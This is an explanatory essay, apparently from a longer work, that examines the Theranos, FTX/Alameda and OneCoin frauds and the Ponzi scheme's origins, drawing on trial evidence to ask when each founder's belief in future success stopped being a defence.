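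Fingertip blood is also harder to test. Adam Rosendorff, a former Theranos laboratory director, testified that red blood cells burst more often in fingertip samples than in samples from a vein, and that their contents can interfere with the result.

The SEC's account of these years describes no false statements by Theranos. But John Carreyrou, the Wall Street Journal reporter whose articles exposed the company in 2015, opens his book *Bad Blood* with a faked demonstration for the drug company Novartis in late 2006. Theranos also had trouble with the drug companies that began studying its technology in 2008 and 2009. A Pfizer representative testified that he found Theranos's answers to technical questions oblique or evasive, and that the two companies had no meaningful dealings after 2008. Such answers, even if not false, suggest that Theranos already had results it preferred not to discuss.

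By 2009 Theranos had almost run out of money. Holmes turned to Balwani, who guaranteed a line of credit and joined the company. They started work on a new analyser, later called the miniLab, which they hoped would combine several testing methods in one box.

### Selling an unfinished device to Walgreens

In early 2010 Holmes and Balwani decided to put miniLabs in shops, although the device wasn't ready. They approached two large chains that the SEC calls Pharmacy A and Grocery A. These are evidently Walgreens and Safeway, which appear by name in Nguyen's opinion.

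Theranos's pitch materials promised that it would start testing blood in Walgreens stores by the end of 2010. This forecast was extremely optimistic, but Holmes may have believed it. According to the SEC, she also told Walgreens that the miniLab could perform about 90% of the tests that a large central laboratory could. This was a claim about what the device could already do, though a defender of Holmes could say she was describing its design.

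She has no such defence for her claim that the device was already on military helicopters. General James Mattis testified at her trial that the military never fielded the Edison or installed it on a medical evacuation flight. Theranos and the Department of Defense did explore using the device in combat, but the project came to nothing. RadarOnline's *Elizabeth Holmes 'Faces New Claims Over Theranos Devices'* (2026) quotes an unnamed former assistant who says that in 2009 Holmes sent her to find a device the military was supposedly testing, and that she came to suspect it didn't exist. This is weak evidence, because RadarOnline is a gossip site and the events were 17 years earlier. If it's accurate, Holmes's claims about the military began before she needed to impress Walgreens.

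Holmes also had to show that somebody independent trusted the technology. She sent Walgreens reports with favourable conclusions about the device, bearing the logos of Pfizer, GlaxoSmithKline and Schering-Plough, and described them in emails as independent technical validation by those companies. Representatives of the companies testified that the companies had neither validated the technology nor allowed Theranos to use their logos. Holmes admitted at trial that she had put the logos on the reports herself. Her claim of independent validation was a false statement about the past, and whatever she thought of the conclusions, she knew who had added the logos. Theranos was unlikely to get real endorsements by then, because its work with the drug companies had gone badly.

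Theranos had been short of customers for its device until Walgreens signed a contract in July 2010 and Safeway signed one in September. Both contracts were for a device that didn't exist yet.

### Summer 2013

In 2011 Walgreens executives warned that Theranos might need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and that each store might need certification as a laboratory. The companies rewrote the contract in 2012 so that stores would collect samples and send them to Theranos's own laboratories until regulators had approved the analysers. Holmes could have used the negotiations to slow down and admit how little the miniLab could do. Instead, the new arrangement made its limits easier to hide, because neither Walgreens staff nor patients would see which machine tested the blood.

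The SEC alleges that as the September 2013 launch approached, Holmes realised the miniLab would not be ready. Theranos had not finished combining the testing methods or completed the scientific checks needed to use any miniLab test on patients. Holmes and Balwani fell back on the Edison. It could run only one kind of test, so in July, two months before the launch, they also asked their engineers to modify other manufacturers' analysers, which normally needed blood from a vein, to work with fingertip samples.

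According to the SEC, Theranos ran at most 12 tests on the Edison and another 50 to 60 on the modified machines. It ran the other hundred or more on the same kinds of equipment other laboratories used, or sent them to outside laboratories. It never used the miniLab to test a patient.

Using other companies' machines was not itself a fraud, and Theranos could have told Walgreens that it would start with conventional equipment and switch when the miniLab was ready. But Holmes had been describing the miniLab as a working product for three years, and this explanation would have revealed that her 2010 claims were false, so Theranos hid the machines.

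In July and August, Theranos collected fingertip blood from visiting Walgreens executives in a room where Holmes had told staff to place Edisons and miniLabs. Theranos then ran some of the tests on the modified machines without telling the visitors. Holmes also had staff put rows of miniLabs in a room in the clinical laboratory and led the executives through it, although none of the devices could legitimately be used there to test patients.

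Former employees described at the trials how Theranos invited important guests, including investors, to watch a device apparently testing their blood. The device was running what employees called a "null protocol", while staff ran some of the samples on other companies' machines out of sight. Such a demonstration takes planning, and it amounts to a false statement even if nobody in the room says anything untrue.

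### What the press and investors heard

Once Theranos had opened in Walgreens, Holmes had to describe the service in public. A Wall Street Journal article published with the launch said Theranos's devices automated more than 1,000 laboratory tests. In June 2014 a Fortune article said Theranos didn't buy any analysers from third parties. The SEC says Holmes told the Fortune reporter by email that he could describe the analytical systems as about the size of a desktop computer. Theranos later used such articles to win over investors.

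Theranos also needed cash urgently. In November 2013 Balwani told Holmes that the company had $15 million left and was spending up to $2 million a week. At the end of the year Walgreens agreed to pay part of a $100 million "innovation fee" early to help Theranos expand into more stores. Walgreens did not know that Theranos was relying on other companies' machines. Theranos also sold shares to investors, raising more than $700 million by 2015.

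The table compares what some of these investors heard with the evidence from the trials.

| What investors heard | What the evidence showed | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Theranos had received $200 million of revenue from the Department of Defense | It had no revenue in 2012 or 2013, and lost $149 million over the two years | False statement of fact |
| It expected a profit of $230 million by the end of 2015 | It reported total income of $1.9 million to the tax authorities for 2015 | Forecast |
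| It had done "a lot of work for special operations command" | The military had explored using the device but never put it in the field | Exaggeration |
| Its partnership with Walgreens was growing | Walgreens had cut the number of stores that would offer the tests | False statement of fact |
| It ran its tests only on its own devices | The Edison ran 12 tests, and other companies' machines ran others | False statement of fact |

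The $230 million profit is the only forecast in the table, but it is hard to defend. A forecast is honest only if the person making it expects it to come true, and Holmes and Balwani received regular reports on the company's finances. The false claim that the army had already paid Theranos $200 million would also have made the projected profit much more plausible to investors who believed it.

Holmes made the remark about special operations on a call in December 2013, and the jury heard a recording. She worded it carefully, saying that Theranos had "created a distributed system that can be used in remote areas". That isn't quite a claim that soldiers were using it, but several investors came away believing they were. According to RadarOnline, Holmes admitted under oath that the military had never used the devices on soldiers.

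The Walgreens claim followed from the limits of the device. Theranos was taking a large share of its samples from veins in the ordinary way, which was one reason Walgreens cut back. But Theranos had raised money partly on the promise of a national rollout, so telling investors about this would have given them reason to doubt its other claims.

### How Theranos kept the problem quiet

Theranos's laboratory staff ran the machines, so the company could not hide the problem from them as Leeson hid account 88888 from London. Erika Cheung, who joined as a laboratory associate straight from college, knew which tests ran on which device. Part of her job was quality control, which meant testing a sample of known concentration and checking whether the result fell within an acceptable range. She testified that about one check in four failed across the system. Staff didn't use a device on patients after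 it had failed, but Cheung reasoned that such a high failure rate suggested a fault in all the devices.

Holmes and Balwani heard these concerns as they arose. Former employees testified that the two dismissed the concerns or blamed something other than the device, and pushed the laboratory to run as many tests as possible on the Edison. Rosendorff said he felt pressure to explain away odd results when patients and doctors complained, and that managers were unwilling to do proper *proficiency testing*, which shows regulators that a laboratory can get accurate results.

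Mark Pandori, another laboratory director, said that Theranos ran its proficiency tests on other companies' machines but ran patient samples on its own. The tests, meant as a neutral check on the laboratory, therefore did not check the Edison. When Theranos ran the same samples on both kinds of machine, Pandori saw large differences in the results.

There is less evidence that Theranos separated its teams to keep anyone from understanding the whole operation. A former assistant cited by RadarOnline recalls that staff worked at separate sites and guesses that this was the purpose. It may have been, but a growing company can have several sites for ordinary reasons. The secrecy that clearly mattered kept outsiders from learning what happened in the laboratory. Many employees knew about the modified machines, but Holmes, Balwani and a few others did most of the talking to investors and Walgreens.

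A technology company can have honest reasons for secrecy. Theranos could have refused to explain how it had modified the analysers on the grounds that competitors might copy the idea, but protecting a trade secret would not have justified showing visitors a machine that only appeared to work. An outsider who is told "we can't discuss that" can't tell whether the secrecy is honest, but he can at least notice that he doesn't know the answer, whereas the visitors to Theranos thought they had seen it for themselves.

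News reports in late 2015 exposed some of the laboratory's problems, including its use of competitors' machines. Around the same time, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, which oversees American blood-testing laboratories, inspected Theranos without warning and found that failures in the laboratory put patients' health in "immediate jeopardy". Holmes hired Kingshuk Das in March 2016 to deal with the findings. He reviewed two years of data and concluded that every test reported from the Edison might have affected a patient, and that the device was unsuitable for clinical use. When he told Holmes that the instruments had apparently not worked "from the very beginning", she blamed poor laboratory controls. Theranos voided all the Edison results and closed its laboratories that year.

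### The mixed verdict

Prosecutors charged Holmes and Balwani with defrauding both investors and patients. The judge ordered separate trials because Holmes said Balwani had abused her during their relationship. In January 2022, after a trial of nearly four months, the jury convicted Holmes of conspiring to defraud investors and of defrauding three of them, who had all invested in 2014. It acquitted her of conspiring to defraud patients and of the remaining patient charges. It couldn't reach a verdict on the charges involving three investors who had bought shares in late 2013.

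Juries don't give reasons for their verdicts, but the evidence suggests some. Patients had bought tests after seeing advertisements and had no dealings with Holmes, while the investors had dealt with her or read documents she supplied. One patient testified that Theranos wrongly told her she had HIV, and another that it gave her incorrect results about her pregnancy, but prosecutors tied the transmission of these results to Balwani, who ran the laboratory. Jurors may also have thought that Holmes believed the tests were accurate enough to sell, whereas it would have been much harder to think she believed the revenue figures.

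The split between the investors is harder to explain. The 2014 investors included the man who heard about the $200 million and the woman who received the $230 million projection, so the jury may have wanted specific numbers. Yet the recorded call was in December 2013, and investors from both years testified that Holmes and Balwani had misled them about the military. A second jury convicted Balwani on every count, including those involving patients, which is a reason not to treat Holmes's acquittals as a finding that Theranos was honest with patients.

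On appeal, Holmes argued that former employees such as Das had given scientific opinions without the checks that courts require for expert witnesses. In February 2025 Nguyen and two other judges agreed that this was true of parts of the testimony, but held that the error was harmless. Other witnesses had reported the same faults, and prosecutors said Holmes had lied about more than the device's reliability. The evidence on the company's finances, its use of other companies' machines, and the drug companies' supposed validation did not depend on Das's analysis, and investors would have been deceived on those points even if the Edison had worked.

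The court also upheld an order that Holmes and Balwani repay $452 million. In December 2025, it refused to rehear the case, according to the Ninth Circuit's *Appendix* (2026), which accompanied a petition to the Supreme Court.

### Her sentence and the clemency request

Judge Edward Davila sentenced Holmes to 135 months in prison, which she began serving in May 2023. On 26 March 2026 he reduced the sentence by a year, to 123 months, under a new guideline for first-time offenders who did not personally cause substantial financial hardship. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Theranos Fraudster Elizabeth Holmes' Sentence Reduced by 1 Year* (2026) reprints part of his order. Hindustan Times' *Theranos founder Elizabeth Holmes will soon move to halfway house* (2026) reports that he also wrote that the reduction did not diminish "the enormity of Holmes's crimes".

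Holmes is due for release on 22 February 2030. ABC News' *Elizabeth Holmes scheduled to move to halfway house in August 2027* (2026) says she will move on 23 August 2027, citing a Justice Department notice. Expansión's *You Can See Everything* (2026) gives February 2027 for the move, which is probably a mistake.

Holmes asked President Trump in 2025 to commute her sentence, and the request seems to be undecided. The Justice Department still listed it as pending in January 2026, according to Fox Business' *Disgraced Theranos founder Elizabeth Holmes asks Trump to commute sentence*. Expansión mentioned it in late November 2026 without reporting a decision. CBS News' *Trump pardons singer Billie Holiday, golfer Stephen Ames and dozens of others* (2026), which covers the clemency Trump granted in the first week of December, doesn't name Holmes, but it names only some of the recipients.

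### When belief stopped being a defence

The evidence that Holmes believed in the device is decent. Theranos developed 300 tests for small samples and kept working on the miniLab for years, which would have been a waste of money if she had only wanted a prop. The SEC says that she never sold any of her shares, but this is limited evidence because the shares didn't trade on any exchange and a large sale by the founder would have alarmed investors. She also benefited from the company without selling. Prosecutors said that she lived in a $15 million mansion and travelled on private jets at Theranos's expense. Still, someone who expected the device to fail would probably have tried to take out some money. In a documentary filmed before she went to prison, she says that she "did not" do anything wrong.

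Even if Holmes was sincere in all of this, or had deceived herself, that would answer only some of the charges, because courts judge intent one statement at a time. She could have been certain that the miniLab would run 200 tests by 2015 and still have known that it ran none in 2013. Investors were entitled to judge the odds for themselves, and several testified that knowing Theranos used other companies' machines would have affected their decision.

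Holmes's belief in future success stopped being a defence when she first made a statement that no later success could make true. That may have been as early as the Novartis demonstration in 2006, if she knew that it was faked. If the SEC is right, it had happened by 2010, when she told Walgreens that the device was on military helicopters. The reports with the drug companies' logos are better evidence, because she admitted under oath to adding the logos. Whichever came first, she had knowingly made false statements before Theranos tested its first patient from a Walgreens store.

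Holmes may have honestly believed some of her other claims for longer. In 2010 she may have thought the miniLab was nearly finished, but she could no longer have thought so in July 2013, when she and Balwani asked engineers to adapt other companies' machines because it wasn't ready. She may have believed the Edison was accurate until 2016, since the data needed interpreting and she could blame the laboratory, though by then a series of employees had told her otherwise.

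Theranos probably didn't begin as a planned fraud. The Novartis demonstration suggests that somebody at the company was willing to fake a result by 2006, but not that Holmes planned to take money for a device she knew would never work. The staged demonstrations for Walgreens came in 2013, when the launch was weeks away and the miniLab wasn't ready. Holmes also seems to have had no way out except to make the technology work. If the miniLab had worked in 2014, Theranos could have moved its tests onto it, stored the other machines and perhaps never had to explain them.

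## FTX and Alameda: customer money as an improvised backstop

Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022 with about $8 billion of its customers' money missing. Alameda Research, a trading firm he also controlled, had taken the money. Like Elizabeth Holmes, he cited his expectations in his defense, saying he had believed Alameda could pay it back. A year after the collapse, a jury convicted him on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy. The verdict doesn't settle whether he meant to misuse deposits from the start or came to depend on an arrangement that began as a convenience.

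*U.S. v. Bankman-Fried* (Parker, 2026), the federal appeals court opinion that upheld the convictions, summarizes the trial evidence, which appeal judges have to read in the way that most favors the prosecution. Three of the main witnesses also had a reason to please prosecutors. Caroline Ellison (Alameda's former chief executive), Gary Wang (FTX's co-founder and chief technology officer) and Nishad Singh (FTX's head of engineering) had all pleaded guilty and agreed to testify. Ellison later got two years in prison, and the other two got none.

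### One owner for both firms

A *crypto exchange* is a website where people buy, sell and store digital currencies. A customer sends it dollars or coins, and her account page shows what the exchange owes her. A *trading firm* buys and sells for its own profit. A *margin loan* is money that a customer borrows to make a bigger trade, using her own assets as security.

Suppose a customer puts up $100, borrows $400 and buys $500 of bitcoin. If the bitcoin falls to $420, she can still repay the loan and keep $20. An exchange will usually sell her coins at about that point without asking her, which traders call *liquidation*. If it waits until the coins are worth only $350, selling them will leave $50 of the loan unpaid. Unless the exchange can cover the $50 itself, other customers will bear the loss.

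Bankman-Fried founded Alameda in 2017 and FTX in 2019. Alameda was FTX's largest customer and its main market maker, the role that Madoff's trading business played in shares. If Alameda had borrowed too much, an exchange with a different owner would have demanded more collateral or sold Alameda's positions, but Bankman-Fried would have been forcing a loss on his own firm.

### Customers' dollars in Alameda's bank accounts

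In its early days FTX had no bank account of its own for customers' dollars. Customers wired money to accounts belonging to Alameda, and later to its subsidiary North Dimension, and FTX credited the deposits to their FTX balances. Inside the company, people explained that banks were reluctant to take on a crypto exchange and Alameda already had accounts. That was plausible, since many banks avoided the industry, and an exchange may legitimately use another company to collect payments if that company passes the money on.

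Prosecutors said Bankman-Fried used the arrangement to take and spend deposits. Wang testified that customers thought they were paying FTX when some of their money "went into Alameda's bank account instead". Bankman-Fried wanted to tell the jury that lawyers had helped to set up North Dimension and had drafted its payment agreement with FTX. When Judge Lewis Kaplan questioned him without the jury present, Bankman-Fried said he couldn't recall discussing the account's purpose with the lawyers, and admitted that they had never told him Alameda could spend customers' deposits. Kaplan kept most of this evidence out because the lawyers hadn't known the important facts. Bankman-Fried's answers show that he had no professional approval for spending the deposits, but not why he first sent them to Alameda.

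Mixing customers' money with a firm's own is called *commingling*, and it makes misuse easy. If a bank account holds $50 million of Alameda's money and $30 million belonging to FTX's customers, and Alameda spends $60 million on a trade, at least $10 million of that is customers' money. The bank statement shows only one payment, so somebody would have to compare the balance with a separate record of what customers are owed to notice the misuse. Alameda's staff could use customers' dollars by paying an ordinary bill, whereas Toshihide Iguchi had to sell particular bonds and forge papers to use customers' property at Daiwa.

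This lets a trader who doesn't check the second record spend customers' money without deciding to. But it also gives a dishonest owner a good excuse, so commingling alone is poor evidence of what he intended.

### A balance below zero

At the end of July 2019, within months of FTX's opening, its programmers changed the software so that Alameda could withdraw more than it had, leaving a negative balance. Most customers could withdraw only what they had, or borrow against collateral.

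Suppose three customers have deposited $100 each, and Alameda, which has deposited nothing, withdraws $80. FTX has $220 left, while each customer's page still shows $100. FTX's ledger is accurate, since it records $300 owed to customers and $80 owed by Alameda. But the customers can't see Alameda's debt, and if all three ask for their money at once, FTX can't pay them in full until Alameda repays it.

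On the day of the change, Bankman-Fried told a Twitter user who was worried about his owning both firms that Alameda's account was "just like everyone else's". This is the best candidate for the first false statement in the case. The small problem it solved was that customers might not trust an exchange whose owner traded on it.

Alameda was also exempt from automatic liquidation and had a credit line that eventually reached $65 billion. The business reason for all these privileges was that a market maker has to place orders quickly, and FTX's software sometimes rejected Alameda's orders for insufficient collateral. Wang testified that the credit line grew from a few million dollars to $1 billion and then to its final size as Alameda kept reaching the limit. Bankman-Fried testified that a software fault had once nearly caused Alameda to be liquidated by mistake, and that he had asked his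 engineers for a safeguard but had not chosen the one they built. FTX gave other market makers credit too, and Parker describes Alameda's line as offered in return for its services.

Prosecutors, however, wrote that Bankman-Fried ordered the privileges soon after founding FTX so that Alameda could profit at other customers' expense (reprinted in HackerNoon's *Understanding the Severity of Bankman-Fried’s Crimes*). A market maker needs credit for trading on the exchange, but Alameda could also withdraw the money and use it elsewhere, which other borrowers couldn't do on such terms. The size of its credit line is also hard to justify. The highest estimate of what Alameda took is about $14 billion, less than a quarter of its limit, so the limit never restrained it.

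WorldCom's accountants had to make new false entries every quarter, and somebody could refuse each time. FTX's programmers changed the software once, and nobody had to approve the withdrawals that followed, so there was no natural occasion to object. Wang and Singh could therefore have agreed to a small exemption for a trading reason and found, three years later, that it had allowed billions of dollars to leave.

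Wang testified that Bankman-Fried had told him Alameda would take no more than FTX earned. In late 2019 or early 2020, Wang looked at the database and found that Alameda's balance was about $200 million below zero, while FTX's total revenue so far was about $150 million. The extra $50 million had probably come from other customers. Bankman-Fried told him to count Alameda's holdings of FTT, a token FTX had created, as well. If Wang remembered this correctly, Bankman-Fried had set a limit, learned that Alameda had passed it, and replaced it with a looser one.

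### Repaying the lenders in June 2022

Alameda also borrowed billions of dollars from crypto lending firms. Its *net asset value* (assets minus debts) was above $40 billion late in 2021 but fell to about $10 billion by June 2022 as crypto prices dropped. Some of its lenders asked for their money back, and Alameda didn't have enough cash to pay them.

Ellison testified that Bankman-Fried told her to repay the lenders with FTX customers' money. Christian Drappi, an Alameda engineer, testified that when an employee asked her at a staff meeting in November 2022 who had made the decision, she answered that Sam had. Somebody secretly recorded the meeting. Her answer is useful evidence because she gave it before she had any deal with prosecutors, though she already had a reason to shift the blame.

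The argument for repaying Alameda's lenders was that it still owned more than it owed, and a default would probably have become public and frightened FTX's customers. Bankman-Fried told the jury he had believed the money could be repaid, while prosecutors said he stole from customers to cover Alameda's losses. These accounts could both be true. Without their agreement, customers' money had become a *backstop*, the money a firm falls back on when every other source has run out.

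The lenders also wanted to see Alameda's accounts. An honest balance sheet would have shown about $10 billion borrowed from FTX. Ellison testified that she prepared seven alternative versions for one lender, Genesis, and that Bankman-Fried chose the seventh, which hid that borrowing. His choice is hard to explain unless he knew that the true version would alarm the lender, even if he was honestly mistaken about what Alameda's assets were worth.

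As far as the evidence shows, neither Ellison nor Singh joined Bankman-Fried's companies to commit fraud, but both had changed by then. Ellison testified that working for him had made her more willing to "lie and steal", and gave the false balance sheets and the use of customers' money as examples. Singh testified that he signed blank checks that helped disguise political donations made with customers' money, and that Bankman-Fried had him backdate and falsify FTX's revenue figures.

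### The run of November 2022

On 2 November 2022 a crypto news site published a version of Alameda's balance sheet. Much of what Alameda owned turned out to be tokens connected with FTX. Customers began to withdraw, and within days FTX couldn't pay them.

Bankman-Fried tweeted, "FTX is fine. Assets are fine." He later told the jury that there was no hole at the time because Alameda still had a net asset value of roughly $10 billion. He deleted the tweet when that value fell to just above zero. Wang said the tweet was false because FTX didn't have enough to pay withdrawals.

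A company can own more than it owes and still be unable to pay. Someone whose only asset is a $500,000 house can't repay $100,000 of other people's savings this afternoon. Alameda was in a worse position because the price of its FTX tokens depended on people trusting FTX, so the assets meant to repay customers lost value as customers left. FTX had also specifically promised customers that it was keeping their money safe and not investing it.

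During the run, Bankman-Fried asked FTX's general counsel, Can Sun, to come up with legal justifications for the missing funds. Sun told him that the theories he could think of didn't fit the facts, and later testified that Bankman-Fried was "not surprised at all". FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November.

### How the shortfall grew

The estimates come from different people using different records, so they aren't a continuous series.

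| Date | Alameda's debt to FTX, or missing customer money | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2019 or early 2020 | $0.2 billion | Wang |
| June 2022 | About $10 billion | Ellison |
| September 2022 | $13.7 billion | Ellison |
| September 2022 | About $14 billion | Wang |
| 1 November 2022 | About $9.2 billion | Peter Easton, an accounting professor who testified for the prosecution |
| At the collapse | About $8 billion | Kaplan, at sentencing |

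The September and 1 November figures come from HackerNoon's *Evidence in the SBF Trial Sets Loss Amount*, which reprints the prosecutors' argument about the size of the loss. The prosecutors attributed the fall to Bankman-Fried sending some money back to FTX to cover withdrawals. This is consistent with his claim that he meant to repay customers, but anyone running a fraud on deposits also has to cover withdrawals, because a customer who can't withdraw will tell the others.

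The September figures also matter for judging Bankman-Fried's testimony. He said he was surprised to learn in October 2022 that Alameda's balance was $8 billion below zero. But Ellison had shared her spreadsheet with him in September, and Singh testified that Bankman-Fried seemed "unsurprised" to hear that Alameda was borrowing $13 billion. At sentencing, Kaplan said Bankman-Fried had repeatedly committed perjury (AP, 2026). That finding is a good reason not to rely on his word alone, though it doesn't show what he believed in 2019.

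### Why repaying customers doesn't settle it

Many FTX customers later got back everything the bankruptcy court said they were owed. Before those payments were made, Samuel Bankman-Fried's lawyers asked for a lighter sentence (Mukasey, Young and colleagues, 2024, *Samuel Bankman-Fried's Sentencing Memorandum*). The journalist Molly White quotes their claim that the harm to customers, lenders and investors was "zero". They described the collapse as a *liquidity crisis*, a shortage of ready cash, at two companies that could eventually have paid everybody.

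One problem with this argument is that the court valued customers' claims at November 2022 prices, when bitcoin was worth about $17,000. A customer who had left one bitcoin with FTX could therefore be "repaid in full" with about $17,000 plus interest, even though a bitcoin cost about $70,000 by March 2024.

Some of the recovery also came from successful investments. Bankman-Fried had put $500 million into Anthropic, an AI company, and the bankruptcy estate sold the stake for $1.34 billion in 2024. Head Topics' *Sam Bankman-Fried Missed $35 Billion Anthropic Windfall After FTX Sold Stake* reports that it might have been worth $35 billion by late 2026. Customers had unknowingly taken the risk of those investments and would have lost more if the investments had failed. Kaplan compared Bankman-Fried to a thief who successfully bets his loot in Las Vegas.

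American courts treat the fraud as complete before anyone knows how the bet turns out. Kaplan told the jury that if Bankman-Fried used deceit to deprive people of their money "even if only for a period of time", an honest belief that they would benefit in the end was no excuse. After the trial, the Supreme Court ruled in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025) that a person who uses an important lie to get someone to agree to a contract and pay money under it commits fraud, even if he doesn't mean to leave the victim worse off. The contractor in that case had lied about who was supplying its paint, but did the painting it had promised.

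Bankman-Fried had a better defence than most defendants, because exchanges that offer margin loans do lend some customers' assets to others. His lawyers argued that these customers had agreed to go without their money for a time. Parker answered that only some customers had chosen margin trading, and that none had agreed to let Alameda take their money under false pretences.

If Bankman-Fried sincerely believed that everyone would be repaid, he could have gone on using customer deposits for years without thinking of himself as a thief. The law doesn't accept that belief as a defence, but it could help explain how the fraud developed.

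### The appeal and the pardon request

On 12 June 2026 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, upheld every conviction, the 25-year sentence and an order to forfeit about $11 billion. Parker called the evidence "conservatively stated, robust". The forfeiture roughly equals the losses Kaplan named at sentencing, which were about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders. Parker acknowledged that the sum was very large given that many victims may get their money back, but said Congress had tied forfeiture to what the defendant obtained.

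Bankman-Fried had also asked Kaplan for a new trial in February 2026, without consulting his lawyers, saying he had three newly discovered witnesses. He later tried to withdraw the request because he said he wouldn't get a fair hearing, but Kaplan refused and denied the motion on 28 April. CoinGeek's *Judge rejects new trial for FTX CEO Sam Bankman-Fried* reports that Kaplan called the claims baseless and thought the motion was part of a plan to rescue Bankman-Fried's reputation.

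On 10 September Bankman-Fried asked the Supreme Court to take his case, though it rejects nearly all such requests. According to Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*, he wants it to decide whether evidence about victims' losses should be allowed in trials like his, and whether the forfeiture is constitutional.

AFP's *Convicted FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried seeking Trump pardon* (2026) reported in June that he had also formally applied to President Trump for a pardon. Protos' *Sam Bankman-Fried needs favor from Trump after failed appeal* said that Trump and the White House had already publicly declined, but Exame's *Magnata fundador da FTX pede que Suprema Corte dos EUA revise sua* (2026) still described the application as pending in September. In late November, BTC-ECHO's *Krypto-Comeback* mentioned both the pardon request and the Supreme Court petition without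 giving an outcome for either, so both seem to have been undecided going into December 2026.

### Convenience or misuse from the start

In the more generous interpretation, FTX used Alameda's bank accounts because it had none of its own, and gave Alameda special treatment because it needed a market maker. Alameda's debt then grew during a boom, when it seemed easily able to repay. When Alameda's lenders demanded repayment in June 2022, Bankman-Fried had to choose between using customer deposits and letting Alameda fail. By November, the exchange depended on assets that nobody would buy at their stated price.

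The prosecutors' account starts with the privileges Alameda received on FTX in 2019. They wrote that Bankman-Fried's crimes came from "a series of decisions made over the course of years" and that he could have stopped at any point. They were arguing against a lighter sentence, so they wanted to rule out a single panicked mistake. But their description fits a fraud that grew step by step, because a series of decisions isn't an overall plan. They needed to show that he knowingly deceived people, not that in 2019 he foresaw an $8 billion shortfall.

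The secrecy is the strongest evidence that Alameda's privileges were more than a convenience. If they were only meant to help a market maker trade, FTX could have told customers about them. Some would have left, and others might have accepted the risk in return for easier trading. Instead, Bankman-Fried publicly wrote that Alameda was an ordinary customer, which was false at the time, whatever he expected Alameda to do with its new privileges. Wang's evidence suggests that by early 2020 Bankman-Fried also knew that Alameda had drawn more than FTX's own earnings.

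There is little sign, though, that Bankman-Fried designed the shortfall. He had no exit plan, and he kept most of his fortune in companies that would collapse if customers lost confidence. He used customers' money for himself, including to buy real estate, but he also put much of it into investments whose gains would have helped him repay customers if they had come in time. By June 2022 he was already facing ruin, which may have made a further gamble look attractive.

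The generous account, in which Bankman-Fried regarded deposits as an emergency backstop, is weakest for late 2021, when he wasn't facing ruin. Alameda's net asset value was above $40 billion, and outside lenders were willing to lend it billions. Its tokens would have been hard to sell quickly, so it couldn't have raised close to $40 billion, but he could have started to repay customers and set a real limit on Alameda's borrowing. He was also FTX's controlling owner, and investors were eager to buy its shares. He bought the Anthropic stake during this period. Singh testified that he often raised concerns about the large sums going to property, celebrities and stadiums. If Bankman-Fried had seen deposits as an emergency backstop, he would probably have tried to repay them while money was easy to raise.

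Kaplan said at sentencing that Bankman-Fried knew his actions were wrong and had made "a very bad bet about the likelihood of getting caught" (The Spokesman-Review, *Sam Bankman-Fried loses bid to overturn crypto fraud conviction*). Bankman-Fried still says he was betting on the assets, and that he was right about them. The evidence supports Kaplan's view that Bankman-Fried knew his actions were wrong by 2022, and probably by early 2020. For the summer of 2019, it shows a false statement and unsafe software, but not that he had already decided to spend his customers' deposits.

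## Frauds planned from the start, and how many are not

In most of the cases so far, investigators had to infer from people's later actions whether the fraud was planned. The founders of OneCoin, a supposed cryptocurrency, discussed their plan in emails before they had sold anything.

### OneCoin

A genuine cryptocurrency normally records who owns each coin on a *blockchain*, a public ledger that many independent computers check. In Bitcoin and some others, people create new coins by *mining*, or running computers that do the calculations the ledger needs. Ruja Ignatova and Karl Sebastian Greenwood founded OneCoin in Sofia, Bulgaria, in 2014. They sold packages of tokens that members could supposedly use to mine coins, and took in more than $4 billion from at least 3.5 million people by the end of 2016.

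US prosecutors quoted the founders' emails in the IRS's *Co-founder of multibillion-dollar cryptocurrency pyramid scheme “OneCoin” pleads guilty* (2022):

- On 9 June 2014, Ignatova told a software company that she wanted to set the coin's price manually and control how much of it people traded.
- On 11 June, she told Greenwood that the business might not be "really clean".
- On 9 August, she listed possible exit strategies. Her first was "Take the money and run and blame someone else for this".
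- On 11 August, Greenwood suggested getting members to think they were mining, so that they wouldn't rush to sell their tokens. Ignatova later wrote, "We are not mining actually", and he asked, "how can this be investigated and found out?"

Prosecutors chose these extracts, and no jury weighed them in Greenwood's case because he pleaded guilty. The founders of honest companies also discuss exit strategies, though running away is not usually the first option they list. The exchange about mining is harder to explain innocently, because Greenwood was asking whether members could discover that the mining computers didn't exist. BehindMLM's *Subpoenaed emails reveal OneCoin was fraudulent from inception* also says that Ignatova had just come from another failed scheme, BigCoin. OneCoin therefore fits the definition of a designed fraud, because its founders discussed a false story, a controlled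 price and a possible escape before the first sale.

The founders had planned to sell a worthless coin, but they still had to improvise, and they apparently hadn't planned how to keep its records consistent. Their company kept a private ledger that it called a blockchain, and by March 2015 they were giving members coins that weren't recorded even there. In August Ignatova told Greenwood that heavy sales had left them with 1.3 billion of these "fake coins" and that "this came unexpected", according to the IRS's *Co-founder of multibillion-dollar cryptocurrency scheme “OneCoin” sentenced to 20 years in prison* (2023). At €0.50 each, the lowest price OneCoin ever quoted, members would have thought those coins were worth €650 million.

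Ignatova flew from Sofia to Athens on 25 October 2017, thirteen days after prosecutors charged her, and nobody has seen her in public since. Authorities in several countries were still looking for her in October 2026, according to СЕГА's *Германия конфискува €10 млн. на криптокралицата Ружа Игнатова* (2026). Greenwood, who had earned more than $300 million, largely from a 5% commission on worldwide sales, received a 20-year prison sentence. The US government has just over $40 million to return to victims, according to Mondaq's *OneCoin Refund 2026*, or about one cent for each dollar they paid.

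### Charles Ponzi's coupons

Ponzi's business is harder to classify because it started from a real price difference. A postal reply coupon let a sender prepay a reply from abroad, because the recipient could exchange it for local stamps. Smithsonian Magazine's *In Ponzi We Trust* explains that a coupon bought in Spain for 30 centavos could be exchanged for a 5-cent American stamp. The peseta had fallen against the dollar, so the exchange offered a theoretical profit of about 10%, and weaker currencies offered more. The State Library of Massachusetts (2019) notes that the scheme appeared legal when Ponzi opened his company in Boston in December 1919.

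Ponzi promised a 50% return in 90 days and usually paid after 45. According to History Guild, 18 people invested $1,800 in January 1920, but he never bought any coupons and paid these investors with newer investors' money. In June alone, 7,824 people brought him $2.5 million, according to American Heritage's *Bubble Bubble No Toil No Trouble*. Investing that money as promised would have required at least 50 million coupons.

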